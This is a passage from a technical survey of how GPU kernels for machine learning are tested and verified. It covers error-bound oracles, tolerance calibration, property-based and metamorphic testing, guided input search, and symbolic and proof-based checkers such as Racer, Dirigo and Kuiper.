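Shi also compared numoracle with tuned tolerances. For Liger, the best fixed tolerances killed 52 of 53 mutants without a false alarm, compared with 50 for numoracle, but those tolerances were chosen using the same inputs and mutants they were tested on.

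A fixed tolerance can reject correct runs when the inputs change. Shi fixed a tolerance for each library and then tried four new kinds of input. The tolerances rejected 29% of correct runs when magnitudes ranged from a thousandth to a thousand, and 30% when the rows had an offset of 1,000. They rejected 2.6% on heavy-tailed data and 0.1% on tiny numbers, but on tiny numbers the absolute tolerance also lets large relative errors pass. numoracle rejected no correct runs on any of the four.

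In a later version, however, 634 of the 17,016 runs on each GPU (3.7%) were inconclusive. All of them involved fp16 activation functions with outputs so large that the error bounds extended beyond the format's range. A test suite needs a rule for such cases, because an inconclusive result is not evidence that the kernel is correct.

### Replaying old bugs

Shi also ran kernels from before and after nine real changes. For the seven changes in Liger and Unsloth, numoracle accepted every run of the new kernels and detected the fault in six of the old ones. The exception was the GEGLU change, where the old kernel was accurate but rounded differently from Hugging Face. The table shows four of the other changes. The tuned tolerances were set using normally distributed inputs, and the numbers in brackets are false alarms on the repaired kernel.

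| Fault | numoracle | Tuned, PyTorch reference | Tuned, fp64 reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm stores row statistics in low precision | 40 of 40 (0) | 35 of 40 (5) | 40 of 40 (0) |
| Cross-entropy doesn't restore the padding mask | 120 of 120 (0) | 83 of 120 (37) | 118 of 120 (2) |
| RMSNorm converts to fp32 in the wrong places | 149 of 160 (0) | 152 of 160 (8) | 91 of 160 (16) |
| Fused layer and loss keep a projection in low precision | 128 of 200 (0) | 1 of 200 (101) | 65 of 200 (82) |

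The choice of reference can matter a lot. With PyTorch as the reference (last row), the test rejected the repaired kernel in about half the runs and detected the fault only once.

The other two bugs were in vLLM's kernel for Mamba2, a type of sequence model that processes its input in chunks. A wrong memory offset corrupted the output when a new sequence began partway through a chunk. numoracle detected this bug in all 120 runs. It also rejected the repaired kernel in 83 of 90 runs on certain layouts, because the kernel still had a second bug, which vLLM fixed later. numoracle accepted the final version every time.

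### What the guarantee assumes

The one-in-a-million figure assumes a model of rounding in which each error averages zero given the earlier ones. Real rounding is deterministic, so the same input gives the same errors every time. The 33,960 accepted runs are good practical evidence, but they share inputs and are far too few to confirm such a small probability. A worst-case mode avoids the assumption, but its bounds are wider, so it misses some faults. It missed one of the old cross-entropy bugs in all 20 fp16 runs with very confident predictions, though the default mode had detected it.

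Hardware can also break the assumptions. The matrix units on both GPUs cut off digits instead of rounding, which biases sums towards zero. Shi measured this and added a worst-case allowance for it, then widened the allowance after a stress test on an A100 produced an error almost twice as large as an early version allowed. The model also excludes kernels that flush subnormals to zero.

Finally, the tester has to describe the kernel's roundings correctly. Shi once described a bf16 product as fp32, and numoracle raised a false alarm. For a KernelBench problem, someone would first have to decide which roundings to permit, since the benchmark deliberately lets kernels change precision.

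### Calibrating tolerances on correct runs

Sarkar proposes a way to set tolerances without error analysis. The method runs a correct kernel on many inputs and records the largest absolute error in each run against an fp64 reference. The absolute tolerance for each operation and number format is the 95th percentile of these errors, multiplied by 1.5.

Sarkar applied this to seven of the faulty kernels described earlier. The test rejected 82.4% of their runs (2,034 of 2,467), up from 73.2% (1,805). False alarms on correct kernels rose from 0 to 20 in 1,882 runs. Most of the gain came from softmax kernels that handle the end of a row incorrectly. For one of them in fp16, the detection rate rose from 28% to 66%.

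Many of the new tolerances are far tighter. The largest change was for attention in fp16, where the tolerance fell from 0.05 to 2.29 × 10^-5, a factor of 2,184. This is smaller than the error of 3.05 × 10^-5 that correct rounding can cause in fp16 for a number just above 0.0625. So unless the test also has a relative tolerance, the method will reject correct kernels whose outputs are somewhat larger than during calibration. Sarkar acknowledges that making the tolerance grow with the output would probably work better.

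The 20 false alarms probably also understate the problem, because Sarkar calibrated and tested on the same runs. When Shi calibrated the method on one set of inputs and applied it to later ones, the method rejected 31% to 41% of correct runs, and 90% to 100% on rows with a variance or mean square near ε. This was a harsh test, because Shi calibrated on normally distributed inputs of a single shape and used the PyTorch reference, while Sarkar's runs had varied shapes and values. With the fp64 reference and other variations, the false-alarm rate was still 23% to 54%.

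*A Contract-Grade Verifier* points out that calibration also needs a kernel already known to be correct. A bound can be derived without one, even for an operation that nobody has implemented before.

### Tolerances in kernel libraries

Library developers sometimes set tolerances so loose that the test checks very little. The vLLM test for Mamba2 used 0.5 for both atol and rtol in most cases. At that setting, a kernel that returns only zeros passes whenever the correct outputs lie between −1 and 1. One of Liger's bf16 tests has an atol of 10^4, which accepts zeros whenever the correct outputs have magnitudes up to 10,000.

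Tolerances also tend to loosen over time. Shi's estimate of about 2.5 loosenings for every tightening comes from an automatic search that flagged 125 code changes as loosenings and 70 as tightenings. A check of 40 from each group confirmed 35 loosenings and 25 tightenings, and the estimate corrects for these error rates. The ratio doesn't show how many loosenings were mistakes. Many were probably meant to stop tests from rejecting correct code, given how often PyTorch's low-precision references cause false alarms. In those cases, a more precise reference would have prevented the false alarms without hiding real faults.

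### Faults that a better bound can't detect

In the test that missed the vLLM offset bug, the choice of inputs and outputs was probably a bigger problem than the tolerance. When Shi replayed the bug on suitable inputs, a check with the same tolerance caught it in 75 of 80 runs. The original test had compared only one part of the output and had left out bf16 runs with several sequences packed together.

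If a faulty kernel returns a result that a correct kernel could also return, any comparison that rejects this result could also reject a correct kernel. Three of the eight mutants that numoracle missed put the constant ε in the wrong place in a normalization. As described earlier, this mistake barely changes the output on ordinary rows. On rows with a variance or mean square near ε, numoracle detected it every time.

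A tester can sometimes get more information from the same inputs by checking more detailed output. Two faults in Liger's cross-entropy kernel did not show up in the average loss, but numoracle detected each in more than half of the runs when the kernel returned a separate loss for every row.

Other faults don't change the output at all for the inputs tested. For example, the ReLU6 kernel that omits its cap would pass even with a tolerance of zero if all inputs were between 0 and 1.

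## Property-based testing and the choice of test inputs

If the test inputs never trigger a fault, finding it requires different inputs, and property-based testing makes choosing them more systematic. The tester writes a generator, which describes the valid inputs, and states properties that every correct output must have. A program then generates many inputs and reports any whose output violates a property.

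### Generators, preconditions and shrinking

*QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) presents the original property-based testing tool, for the programming language Haskell. One property in the paper is that reversing a list twice gives back the same list. The tool tests this on 100 random lists and prints either a confirmation or a list for which the property fails.

Some properties hold only under a precondition. For example, inserting a number into a list in the right place gives an ordered list only if the list was already ordered. QuickCheck can discard inputs that violate the precondition, but this skews the test toward short lists, which are more likely to be ordered by chance. In one run, 49% of the remaining lists were empty and 32% had a single element. Claessen and Hughes recommend a generator that produces only ordered lists.

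Kernel tests have the same problem. If each score had a 1 in 20 chance of being non-finite, a row of 256 scores would be entirely finite about twice in a million tries, so a property that needs finite rows would almost never run. *TENSURE* (Mahathevan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 3.3% of the tensor expressions from a general-purpose generator were valid. The paper's own generator follows the rules for matching dimensions, and all its expressions are valid.

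Hypothesis is a property-based testing library for Python. According to its *Strategies Reference*, its floating-point generator can produce NaN, infinities and subnormals unless the tester excludes them. The generator supports widths of 16, 32 and 64 bits, so a tester who wants bf16 inputs has to round the 32-bit values. Hypothesis also raises an error if the tester requests subnormals while the program treats them as zero. Without that error, the test would run on zeros and appear to cover subnormals.

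When Hypothesis finds a failure, it shrinks the input by removing elements and simplifying values, keeping a change only if the test still fails. One softmax kernel in Sarkar's collection pads rows with 0 instead of −∞. If it fails on 1,025 random scores, shrinking could reduce them to three zeros. The kernel would add a fourth zero as padding and return 1/4 for each score instead of 1/3. Rows of one or two scores would pass because their lengths are already powers of two and need no padding. Sarkar's tool also reduced this failure to a row of three.

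When Hypothesis shrinks a failing input, it ranks finite numbers as simpler than infinity, and infinity as simpler than NaN. If the shrunken input still contains a NaN, the NaN is probably essential to the failure.

### A test for softmax

A generator for softmax can pick one of these kinds of row at random:

| Kind of row | Contents |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | Standard normal numbers |
| Scaled | Normal numbers times a power of ten, from 10^-4 to 10^4 |
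| Constant | One number repeated |
| Tied | Numbers picked from only two or three values |
| Subnormal | Subnormal scores, or scores about 90 apart |
| Masked | −∞ at random positions, in the whole first block, or everywhere |
| Non-finite | One NaN or +∞ in an ordinary row |

Subnormal scores alone are a weak test of softmax, because their exponentials all round to 1. A gap of 90 between two scores is more useful in fp32, since it makes the smaller *output* subnormal. The generator should also vary the row length. Sarkar picks from lengths such as 1, 3, 7, 256 and 1,025.

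Other tools also divide numbers into classes. Rust's proptest library has separate generators for normal, subnormal, zero, infinite and NaN values, according to Docs.rs. *LARK* (2026), which concerns machine-checked proofs about kernels, compares its definitions of GPU operations with real hardware on inputs drawn from finite numbers, zeros, powers of two and −∞. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues' four input sets cover only ordinary inputs, mild scaling and a change of sign.

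The test then checks five properties:

- Range. Every output is between 0 and 1.
- Sum. The outputs of a row add up to 1.
- Added constant. Adding the same number to every score leaves the outputs unchanged.
- Permutation. Reordering the scores reorders the outputs in the same way.
- Non-finite positions. NaN and infinity appear exactly where they do in the reference output.

The range and sum properties apply only to rows with at least one finite score and no NaN or +∞. The added-constant and permutation properties are metamorphic relations, which link the outputs on related inputs, so neither needs a reference.

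The table shows which properties catch six faults, provided the generator supplies suitable rows and the comparison accepts NaN in matching positions.

| Fault | Range | Sum | Added constant | Permutation | Non-finite positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't subtract the row maximum | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Pads the row with 0 instead of −∞ | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Doesn't rescale the running sum when the maximum rises | no | yes | no | yes | no |
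| Swaps two outputs | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Treats NaN as a masked position | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Computes 2^x instead of e^x | no | no | no | no | no |

With the padding fault, the outputs for the row (1, 2, 3) add up to 0.968. Adding 10 to every score makes the extra zero negligible, so the largest output rises from 0.644 to 0.665 when it should stay the same. A fully masked row also exposes the fault, because the kernel returns zeros where PyTorch's softmax returns NaN.

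The missing rescaling affects online softmax, the method that fused attention kernels use to compute softmax with a running maximum. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (2025) contrasts this method with storing every exponential. Without the rescaling, the outputs for (1, 2, 3) add up to about 0.50 instead of 1. The outputs for (3, 2, 1) are still correct because the largest value comes first, so the running maximum never changes.

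None of the five properties detects a kernel that uses the wrong base for the exponential. GPUs have a fast instruction for powers of two, so kernels often compute e^x as 2^(1.4427x). A kernel that omits the factor 1.4427 returns (0.143, 0.286, 0.571) for (1, 2, 3) instead of (0.090, 0.245, 0.665). The result is the correct softmax of different scores, so every property holds. A kernel that returns 1/n for each of n scores, whatever their values, also passes the first four.

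The ratio of two softmax outputs must also equal e raised to the difference of their scores. For the scores 0 and 1, the ratio should be about 2.718, but the faulty kernel gives 2. This and the sum property together determine softmax completely on rows of finite scores.

A direct comparison with a high-precision reference would also catch the wrong base, so a tester who has such a reference should keep using it. The relations are still useful because they create inputs the tester may not have thought of. Adding 128 to an ordinary row, for instance, causes overflow in a kernel that doesn't subtract the maximum. The relations can also reveal a mistake that the kernel and the reference share.

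### Where rounding makes a relation approximate

Claessen and Hughes warn that addition is associative for integers but not for floating-point numbers. Even properties that look safe can fail. The Jupyter Tutorial's page *Hypothesis* tests whether the mean of a list lies between its minimum and maximum, and the Hypothesis library finds a counterexample. In double precision, the computed mean of three copies of 0.1 is 0.10000000000000002, which is larger than the maximum.

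Of the softmax properties, only the one about non-finite positions needs no tolerance. For three equal scores in bf16, each output rounds from 1/3 to 0.333984, so the outputs sum to 1.00195 instead of 1. The error can be larger in fp16. With 393,216 equal scores, each output should be 42.67 times the smallest subnormal but rounds to 43 times, making the exact sum of the outputs 0.8% too high. Reordering a row changes the order of addition, so the permuted outputs may differ from the originals in their last digits.

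Adding a constant can also round the scores before the kernel starts, as with the bf16 offsets discussed earlier. A tester can avoid this by choosing numbers for which the addition is exact, such as integer scores from 0 to 15 and a constant of 128, which work in fp32, fp16 and bf16. If the kernel subtracts the maximum before doing anything else, the outputs with and without the constant should then agree bit for bit.

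### Relations for matrix products, normalization and reductions

| Operation | Relation | Effect of rounding | Can expose | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix product | A times the identity matrix gives A | none | wrong indices, fp32 inputs shortened to TF32 | fp16 running sums with fp16 inputs |
| Matrix product | Doubling A doubles the result | none, without overflow or subnormals | overflow in an intermediate result | dropped products |
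| Matrix product | (AB)v = A(Bv) for a vector v | approximate | wrong indices, large missing terms | errors comparable to rounding |
| RMSNorm | Doubling a row changes nothing | small, if ε is negligible | missing square root | misplaced ε |
| LayerNorm | Adding a constant to a row changes nothing | approximate | unstable variance formula | wrong scale factor |
| Maximum | Reordering changes nothing | none | NaN handling that depends on order | wrong answer in every order |
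| Mean | Reordering changes nothing | approximate | skipped elements | wrong divisor |

The RMSNorm relation catches the missing square root, which a test on standard normal data alone misses. Doubling a row of this data raises its mean square from about 1 to about 4, so the faulty kernel's output halves.

Doubling a row can change the output of a correct kernel if the mean square is close to ε. To avoid this, the tester can also multiply ε by 4, so that √(mean square + ε) exactly doubles. This test also detects kernels that add ε in the wrong place. For a row with a mean square of 10^-12 and an ε of 10^-6, a kernel that adds ε after taking the root multiplies the row by 500,000. With the row doubled and ε multiplied by 4, it multiplies the original values by 333,333.

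The choice of permutation can matter too. Suppose a kernel averages only the first 4,096 of a million uniform random numbers. It returns about 0.5 before and after a random shuffle, so the relation holds. If the tester instead sorts the numbers in ascending order, the kernel returns about 0.002 and the relation fails.

For sums and matrix products, small integer inputs can remove rounding. If every matrix entry is an integer from −3 to 3, a sum of 131,072 products never exceeds 1,179,648 in magnitude. fp32 represents all integers of that size exactly, so every order of addition gives the same answer and the tolerance can be zero. A kernel that drops one product from each sum gets about 73% of its outputs wrong, because about 73% of the dropped products are nonzero. With KernelBench's uniform inputs and a tolerance of 10^-2, the same fault always passes. Integer inputs don't test rounding,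 so they can only supplement ordinary inputs.

Mahathevan and colleagues apply metamorphic relations to compilers that generate kernels for sparse tensors, in which most elements are zero. Their tool reorders the factors of an expression or changes how the tensors are stored, neither of which should affect the result. In one example, the compiler TACO generates code that multiplies each row of a matrix by a number and adds up the rows. The code works when it stores the result as an ordinary array, but with sparse storage it doesn't return to the start of the result for each new row, so it writes the products one after another instead of adding them. Over 60% of the generated tests made TACO crash or produce wrong code.

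They compare results only within one environment to reduce false alarms from rounding differences between environments. Some false alarms may remain because, although swapping two factors doesn't change their product, regrouping three can change its last digit.

A test can also check that a kernel leaves its inputs unchanged. Li and colleagues point out in *KernelMutate* that the ReLU kernel described earlier, which overwrites its input array, passes even this check if all the inputs are nonnegative.

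### Sarkar's comparison of seven input strategies

Sarkar measured how much the choice of inputs matters. He ran each of the 26 kernels in his collection, 10 faulty and 16 correct, eight times under each of seven strategies. The strategies varied the inputs' shapes, number formats or values but kept the tolerances the same.

| Strategy | Inputs | Faulty runs rejected | Correct runs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
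| Adversarial | Zeros, tiny, large, wide-ranging and non-finite values | 99% | 94% |
| NaN-injected | 5% of elements replaced by NaN, infinity or 0 | 94% | 73% |
| Boundary | Dimensions such as 1, 3 and 7 | 78% | 0% |
| fp32 only | Mixed shapes | 74% | 0% |
| fp16 only | Mixed shapes | 74% | 2% |
| Default | Mixed shapes and formats | 71% | 0% |
| Regular | Dimensions such as 128, 256 and 512 | 64% | 0% |

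Unless stated otherwise, values are uniform between −10 and 10.

Sarkar recommends boundary shapes as the standard test. However, the percentages are shares of runs, and a developer cares more about whether a strategy ever detects a given faulty kernel. His results for individual kernels imply that the boundary and default strategies each rejected all ten faulty kernels at least once. The regular strategy never rejected either of the two softmax kernels with padding faults, because all its row lengths were powers of two.

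Boundary shapes raised the detection rate for the two softmax kernels from 25% to 100% and from 38% to 62%, but lowered it from 50% to 25% for an attention kernel that fails to divide its scores by √D, where D is the length of each vector. The rate probably fell because the missing division changes the result less when D is small, and not at all when D is 1. Each kernel had only eight runs, so a difference of 25 points is two runs, but the effect of D is still a good reason to include both small and ordinary shapes.

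The 99% for adversarial values is weak evidence that they detect faults, because Sarkar's oracle rejects any output that contains NaN, even if the reference has a NaN in the same place. One adversarial value in five comes from the non-finite class, so a ReLU on 20 elements receives at least one non-finite value 99% of the time. A kernel that propagates NaN will therefore usually fail, whether or not it is faulty. If half of all kernels were faulty, a rejected run would raise the probability of a fault only from 50% to 51%. Sarkar acknowledges that his data can't separate real errors from propagated NaNs.

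A better oracle requires the kernel's output to have NaN in the same positions as the reference output, as Shah and Shrestha's verifier does. The same adversarial inputs then test whether the kernel handles NaN correctly, and the oracle still compares the remaining elements numerically. Non-finite values should also have their own test cases, as in the softmax generator above, because a single NaN can turn a whole row of outputs into NaN and hide any other fault there.

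Comparing NaN positions doesn't remove every false alarm. The full suite that Li and colleagues ran flagged seven of Sarkar's correct kernels, with 14 failures in total. The NaN positions differed in six of these failures, and the values differed in the other eight. The researchers didn't save the outputs, so they couldn't determine the cause.

The fp64 reference is a plausible cause, because squares that overflow in fp32, such as those in RMSNorm, can stay finite in fp64. Even a correct translation of the formula can then disagree with the reference. A tester can also run the reference in the kernel's own format and treat the case as inconclusive if that version overflows too.

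### PyTorch's OpInfo tests

PyTorch has a large collection of test inputs called OpInfo, which supplies samples with different shapes, number formats and arguments for each operation. `linalg.vector_norm`, which computes the length of a vector, has hundreds of samples. Developers wrote the sampling code for each operation by hand, so OpInfo resembles a set of input generators used to test only one property, agreement with a reference.

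*Agentic Operator Generation for ML ASICs* describes TritorX, a Meta system that uses OpInfo to test model-written kernels for Meta's own accelerator chips. TritorX runs each kernel on OpInfo's sample inputs and compares the outputs with those of PyTorch's CPU version, using a tolerance that depends on the number format. When a test fails, the language model receives the error and revises the kernel. Across all runs, TritorX produced kernels that passed every test for 481 of 568 operations (84.7%). Those 481 operations have more than 20,000 tests in total. The 568 exclude operations with random outputs, operations on complex numbers, and any with 900 or more tests.

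The researchers then recorded the inputs that each operation received during one training step of four models. Only 80% to 84% of the relevant kernels that had passed OpInfo passed on these recorded inputs. After further revision, the share rose to between 87% and 100%.

About one in five kernels failed on a real model after passing a test suite far larger than KernelBench's, although the paper presents the 80% that worked as a sign of robustness. The language model had revised its kernels until they passed OpInfo, so some may have overfit the samples. Some failures may also be unsupported shapes or arguments rather than wrong numbers. Either way, recorded inputs are easy to add to a generator, although they cover only the cases that came up when the recorded models ran.

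### Searching for the worst input

A generator normally draws each input without regard to earlier results. A guided search measures how badly the kernel did on each input and uses the result to choose the next one. A simple version works like this:

1. Generate an input and compute its score, for example the kernel's error.
2. Change the input slightly, by scaling an element, adding an offset or swapping two values.
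3. Keep the change if the score rises. Otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat until the kernel fails or the time runs out.

Hypothesis supports this through its `target` function, which steers generation towards inputs with higher scores. Xscope, described earlier, also uses a guided search to find inputs that cause floating-point exceptions.

Guided search works well for cancellation because the error grows gradually. In a LayerNorm kernel with the one-pass variance formula, doubling a large offset roughly quadruples the error. A search that starts with an offset of one standard deviation and keeps doubling it passes the failure point, estimated earlier at about 600 standard deviations, after ten doublings.

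A search that maximizes absolute error mostly finds large inputs, where correct kernels also have large absolute errors. One that maximizes relative error finds inputs whose results are near zero, where correct kernels also have large relative errors. Scoring each input by its error divided by a rounding-error bound derived for that input avoids both problems, because a score above 1 means that the error is larger than rounding can explain.

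Li and colleagues instead choose test inputs based on the kernel's source code. Their program looks for code patterns associated with particular faults and first runs the kinds of input that exposed those faults before. On 838 published kernels, this flagged the same 692 as a fixed suite and took 48 GPU-hours instead of 65. The saving is weak evidence that choosing inputs this way helps, because the two suites also differed in other ways. Eight fp16 and bf16 runs per kernel were enough to flag 682 of the 692, mostly because the kernels didn't support those formats. Boundary values flagged the other ten.

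Guided search is much less useful for branches. A ReLU6 kernel without its cap has zero error for every input up to 6, so moving from 1 to 5 doesn't improve the score. A tester who knows about the threshold can use the distance to 6 as the score instead. A fault that affects only an input of exactly 0.5 is even harder to find, because the error is zero on both sides and even a search that gets very close may step over it.

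## Checking all inputs by symbolic execution, enumeration or proof

Some kernels have few enough possible inputs that a tester can try them all. An activation function works on one number at a time, and fp16 and bf16 have only 65,536 bit patterns each. fp32 has about 4.3 billion, which would fit in three tensors the size of KernelBench's current ReLU input. Trying them all would expose the ReLU6 kernel without its cap and the hardshrink kernel that keeps values equal to its threshold. Because the test runs the real arithmetic, it also covers overflow, subnormals and NaN. But it uses a particular array shape, so a kernel that mishandles the leftover elements when an array doesn't divide evenly into blocks could still pass.

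Enumeration becomes infeasible once an output depends on several inputs. Even a softmax row of three fp32 scores has 2^96 possible inputs, or about 8 × 10^28. To cover them all, a checker has to compare formulas instead of numbers.

### Running a kernel on variables

Symbolic execution runs a program on variables, so each output is a formula. Suppose one kernel adds x and y and squares the sum, while another computes x² + 2xy + y². Subtracting the second formula from the first gives

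(x + y)² − (x² + 2xy + y²) = 0

for all x and y, so the kernels are equivalent. If the second kernel left out the factor of 2, the difference would be xy. Setting x and y to 1 would then give a counterexample, because the first kernel returns 4 and the second 3. The comparison needs no tolerance, since the formulas contain no rounding errors.

Racer, the symbolic checker by Vu and Tan, does this for compiled GPU code:

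1. It compiles the kernel and the reference to PTX, the lowest-level instruction set that NVIDIA documents.
2. It gives every input element its own variable and runs every thread, which leaves a formula in each output element.
3. It subtracts matching formulas and uses SymPy, a computer algebra library, to try to simplify the difference to zero.
4. If that fails, it substitutes concrete numbers and evaluates both formulas with exact fractions, or with guaranteed bounds for functions such as exponentials. A nonzero difference is a counterexample.
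5. If the formulas agree on those numbers, Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying given conditions, looks for an input on which they differ. It can find isolated points such as the hardshrink threshold.

If every step fails, the verdict is "unknown".

One fault that Racer rediscovered was in vLLM's kernel for rotary embeddings, which rotate pairs of numbers. For one type of model, the kernel should pair neighbouring elements, but it paired elements half a row apart. In a row of four, the first output should be c·x₀ − s·x₁, but the kernel computed c·x₀ − s·x₂. The difference is s·(x₁ − x₂), which is zero only when s is 0 or x₁ equals x₂, so almost any random input would expose this fault too if a test compared the kernel with the correct pairing.

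Large tensors would require thousands of proofs if each output element were proved separately, but many elements have the same formula with different variables. Racer proves one element and reuses the proof for another after checking that renaming the variables turns the first element's pair of formulas into the second's. For one attention kernel, 16 proofs covered 8,192 output elements.

### Racer's 82 bugs

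In October 2026, Vu and Tan reported running Racer on 2,408 production kernels and finding 82 bugs in 23 libraries, 76 of them previously unknown. Of those 76, 41 had been confirmed. Developers had fixed 29 and acknowledged four, and independent contributors had validated eight.

They give four reasons why tests miss such bugs, and also estimate how many bugs a tester could find by trying every possible tensor input:

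| Why tests miss the bug | Example | Bugs | Found by trying every input |
|---|---|---|---|
| The triggering value is rare | Hardshrink keeps values equal to its threshold | 7 | 7 |
| The result depends on something the test doesn't vary | A sum starts from whatever was already in memory | 11 | 0 |
| The test doesn't check everything the kernel writes | A kernel writes 4,032 numbers past the end of a 64-element output | 6 | 0 |
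| The error is within the tolerance | InstanceNorm adds ε instead of subtracting it | 6 | 0 |
| Other | Rotary embedding pairs the wrong elements | 52 | 40 |
| Total | | 82 | 47 |

Vu and Tan arrived at the 47 by going through the bugs and judging whether a tester with unlimited computing power, a correct reference and the right launch settings would find each one. The number does not come from a test campaign.

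Testing could still catch some of the other 35 bugs. Filling the output memory with NaN before each run would expose the sum that starts from old data, and placing known values after the end of the output would reveal the 4,032 extra writes. Both are small additions to an ordinary test, but the estimate leaves them out because neither changes the input tensor.

The four reasons account for only 30 of the 82 bugs. Detecting the 40 bugs in the last category requires only a comparison with an independent reference in the right configuration. The existing tests didn't reach the faulty code, shared its mistake or made no such comparison. Conventional tests with better coverage could therefore have caught many of the bugs without symbolic execution.

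According to Racer's own records, its checks for races and memory errors exposed 35 bugs, and comparing formulas exposed 41. Substituting concrete numbers produced the counterexample for 36 of those 41, and Z3 found the counterexample for four. Simplifying the difference between the formulas was enough for only one. People found the remaining six bugs by reading code on which Racer had returned "unknown".

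On the same 82 bugs, NVIDIA's compute-sanitizer, which looks for memory errors and races while a kernel runs, detected 18. Volta, an earlier symbolic checker, detected nine. This comparison can't show which bugs Racer misses, because all 82 were found with Racer.

For 1,698 of the 2,408 kernels (70.5%), Racer proved equivalence in at least one configuration and found no sign of a bug in any other. It rejected 499 (20.7%) without running them, for example because a memory address depended on the data. It flagged possible bugs in another 197 (8.2%), which someone had to examine, and timed out on the remaining 14.

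Each proof covers every input value but only the tensor shapes and launch settings tested. A proof for rows of 256 elements does not show that the kernel is correct for rows of 257, where padding faults like those in Sarkar's softmax kernels would appear.

### One output location, every input

Dirigo, the checker that Biberstein and colleagues presented in September 2026, checks one output location for every input, whereas an ordinary test checks every output location on one input. They argue that even if very few inputs expose a fault, those that do usually produce wrong values in many output locations, which they call the output-space hypothesis.

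The convolution kernel that sums only half of each column shows how the method works. Dirigo picks one output location and traces back to all the values that affect it. Fixing the location turns the thread numbers and memory addresses into constants, which makes the formulas much simpler. The reference computes GELU(S₆₄) + b, where S₆₄ is the sum of all 64 minimums in the column and b is a constant added at the end. The kernel instead computes GELU(S₃₂) + b, where S₃₂ is the sum of only 32 of those minimums.

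Z3 then looks for values that make the two results differ. It can make the whole column positive because it isn't restricted to likely draws from a normal distribution. Dirigo works back through the convolution to find program inputs that produce such values, then runs both programs on them to confirm the error.

Biberstein and colleagues applied Dirigo to 6,988 AI-written CUDA programs from Sakana AI's archive, all of which had passed differential testing. Dirigo found faults in 600 programs (8.6%) and none in 3,341. It ran out of time on 1,175 and couldn't handle 1,872, so it reached no verdict on 44%. Among the programs with a verdict, 15% were faulty.

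| Kind of fault | Programs | Also flagged by compute-sanitizer |
|---|---|---|
| Threads don't synchronize correctly | 220 | 220 |
| Faulty exchange of values within a warp, a group of 32 threads | 73 | 14 |
| Access outside an array, or reading uninitialized memory | 81 | 58 |
| Wrong computation | 226 | 3 |
| Total | 600 | 295 |

For each of the 226 wrong computations, Dirigo found an input that produces an error well above the tolerance. The other 374 programs break the rules of CUDA, but some may still return correct numbers on the GPUs where people run them. The 600 programs are not all independent mistakes, because the archive contains many near-copies of the same solution. They belong to 68 tasks, and 135 of the wrong computations come from only three of those tasks.

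Of the 226 wrong computations, 218 were visible at the first location sampled and 213 at every location sampled. This supports the output-space hypothesis, but the sample is biased towards it because Dirigo is more likely to find faults that affect many locations. Checking five random locations has a 97% chance of exposing a fault that affects half the output, but only a 0.5% chance of exposing one that affects one element in a thousand.

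Dirigo partly compensates by starting with the first and last threads, the boundaries between warps and any rarely used branch. It found the two rarest faults after checking 32 and 1,289 locations in this order, while checking locations in sequence had not found them after 668 and 9,083. For 1,646 programs, Dirigo checked every output location and found no fault, so the sampling problem does not apply to them.

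### What other systems prove

*Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* describes Volta, which compares two compiled kernels. In *ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes annotations and proofs, and verification programs check them. Martínez and Sorensen generate kernels in Kuiper, a language in which programs must include proofs. *RESOLVE* combines tests with proofs about simplified versions of a kernel.

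| System | What it proves | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Volta | Matching parts of two kernels compute the same formula, without races or deadlocks | Verified convolutions, matrix products and attention |
| ProofWright | No invalid memory accesses or races; for simple kernels, also the right formula | 74% and 14% of KernelBench's single operations |
| Kuiper | Memory safety, no races and the right formula | All 100 single operations |
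| RESOLVE | Simplified versions of the kernel and reference satisfy the same mathematical specification | 11 of the 14 kernels taken through the full process |

Volta runs the threads in one fixed order. Its developers prove that if this run reveals no race or deadlock, every other order gives the same formulas. However, Volta compares the two kernels one thread block at a time, and the evaluation checked only the first block of each, so a mistake in the last, partly filled block could go unnoticed. Volta also can't compare kernels that divide the work differently among blocks.

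ProofWright's safety checks use permissions. A thread needs full permission, counted as 1, to write to a memory location and a fraction of that to read it, and the permissions for a location can never total more than 1. If the verifier proves that the threads stay within these limits, no two threads can write to the same location at once. The proofs can cover every array length that meets the stated conditions, whereas Racer and Dirigo work with fixed shapes.

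Some races don't affect the output. Chatterjee and colleagues describe a sigmoid kernel written by GPT-4.1 in which threads from different blocks write to the same final elements. In the code they print, this can happen only if each block has one or two threads, and those threads all write the same value. The race still breaks CUDA's rules, but comparing outputs would be unlikely to detect it.

To show that a ProofWright kernel computes the right function, a program first translates the PyTorch code into formal definitions. A language model then generates a candidate formula, and a proof checker verifies that it is equivalent to the definitions. The model also translates the formula into annotations for the CUDA code, and a person has to check that translation. So far, these proofs cover only element-wise operations.

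Kuiper avoids that gap by generating the CUDA code from the verified program. The result still depends on the specification, because a kernel that returns zeros can satisfy a specification that requires only safety. A person therefore reviews each specification and the small unverified programs that connect the kernels to KernelBench.

The RESOLVE system can handle kernels with hardware features that Kuiper doesn't support. A language model rewrites both the kernel and the reference with as little parallelism as possible, then writes Kuiper versions of them. At each step, the new version must match the old one bit for bit on all test inputs. The proof covers every input to the Kuiper versions, but only tests connect those versions to the original programs.

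RESOLVE also tests for races by delaying some threads and checking whether the output changes. This detected 92 of 143 inserted synchronization faults. Of the 51 it missed, 28 never changed the output and three were in code that never ran. The other 20 involved threads within a single warp, which RESOLVE can't delay separately.

Two of the 100 kernels in its collection did nothing, although both had passed KernelBench's check. They were supposed to compute ELU and hardtanh, which by default leave numbers between 0 and 1 unchanged. If the test inputs were drawn uniformly from that range and the program returned its input, that would explain why both passed.

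### Real numbers don't overflow or round

Racer, Dirigo and Volta treat floating-point values as real numbers. So do most of the Kuiper proofs, including those in RESOLVE, while ProofWright uses real numbers or integers. None of these numbers overflow, underflow to zero or lose digits to rounding. A kernel can therefore have a valid proof of equivalence and still return wrong results on a GPU.

The one-pass variance formula is an example. For a row of two numbers, a and b, it computes

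(a² + b²)/2 − ((a + b)/2)²

With the mean m = (a + b)/2, the two-pass method computes

((a − m)² + (b − m)²)/2

Both formulas simplify to (a − b)²/4, so a symbolic checker accepts either as a replacement for the other. But for the earlier row (9,999, 10,001), whose variance is 1, the one-pass method returns 0 in fp32. The proof holds for exact arithmetic but doesn't cover the rounding that causes this error.

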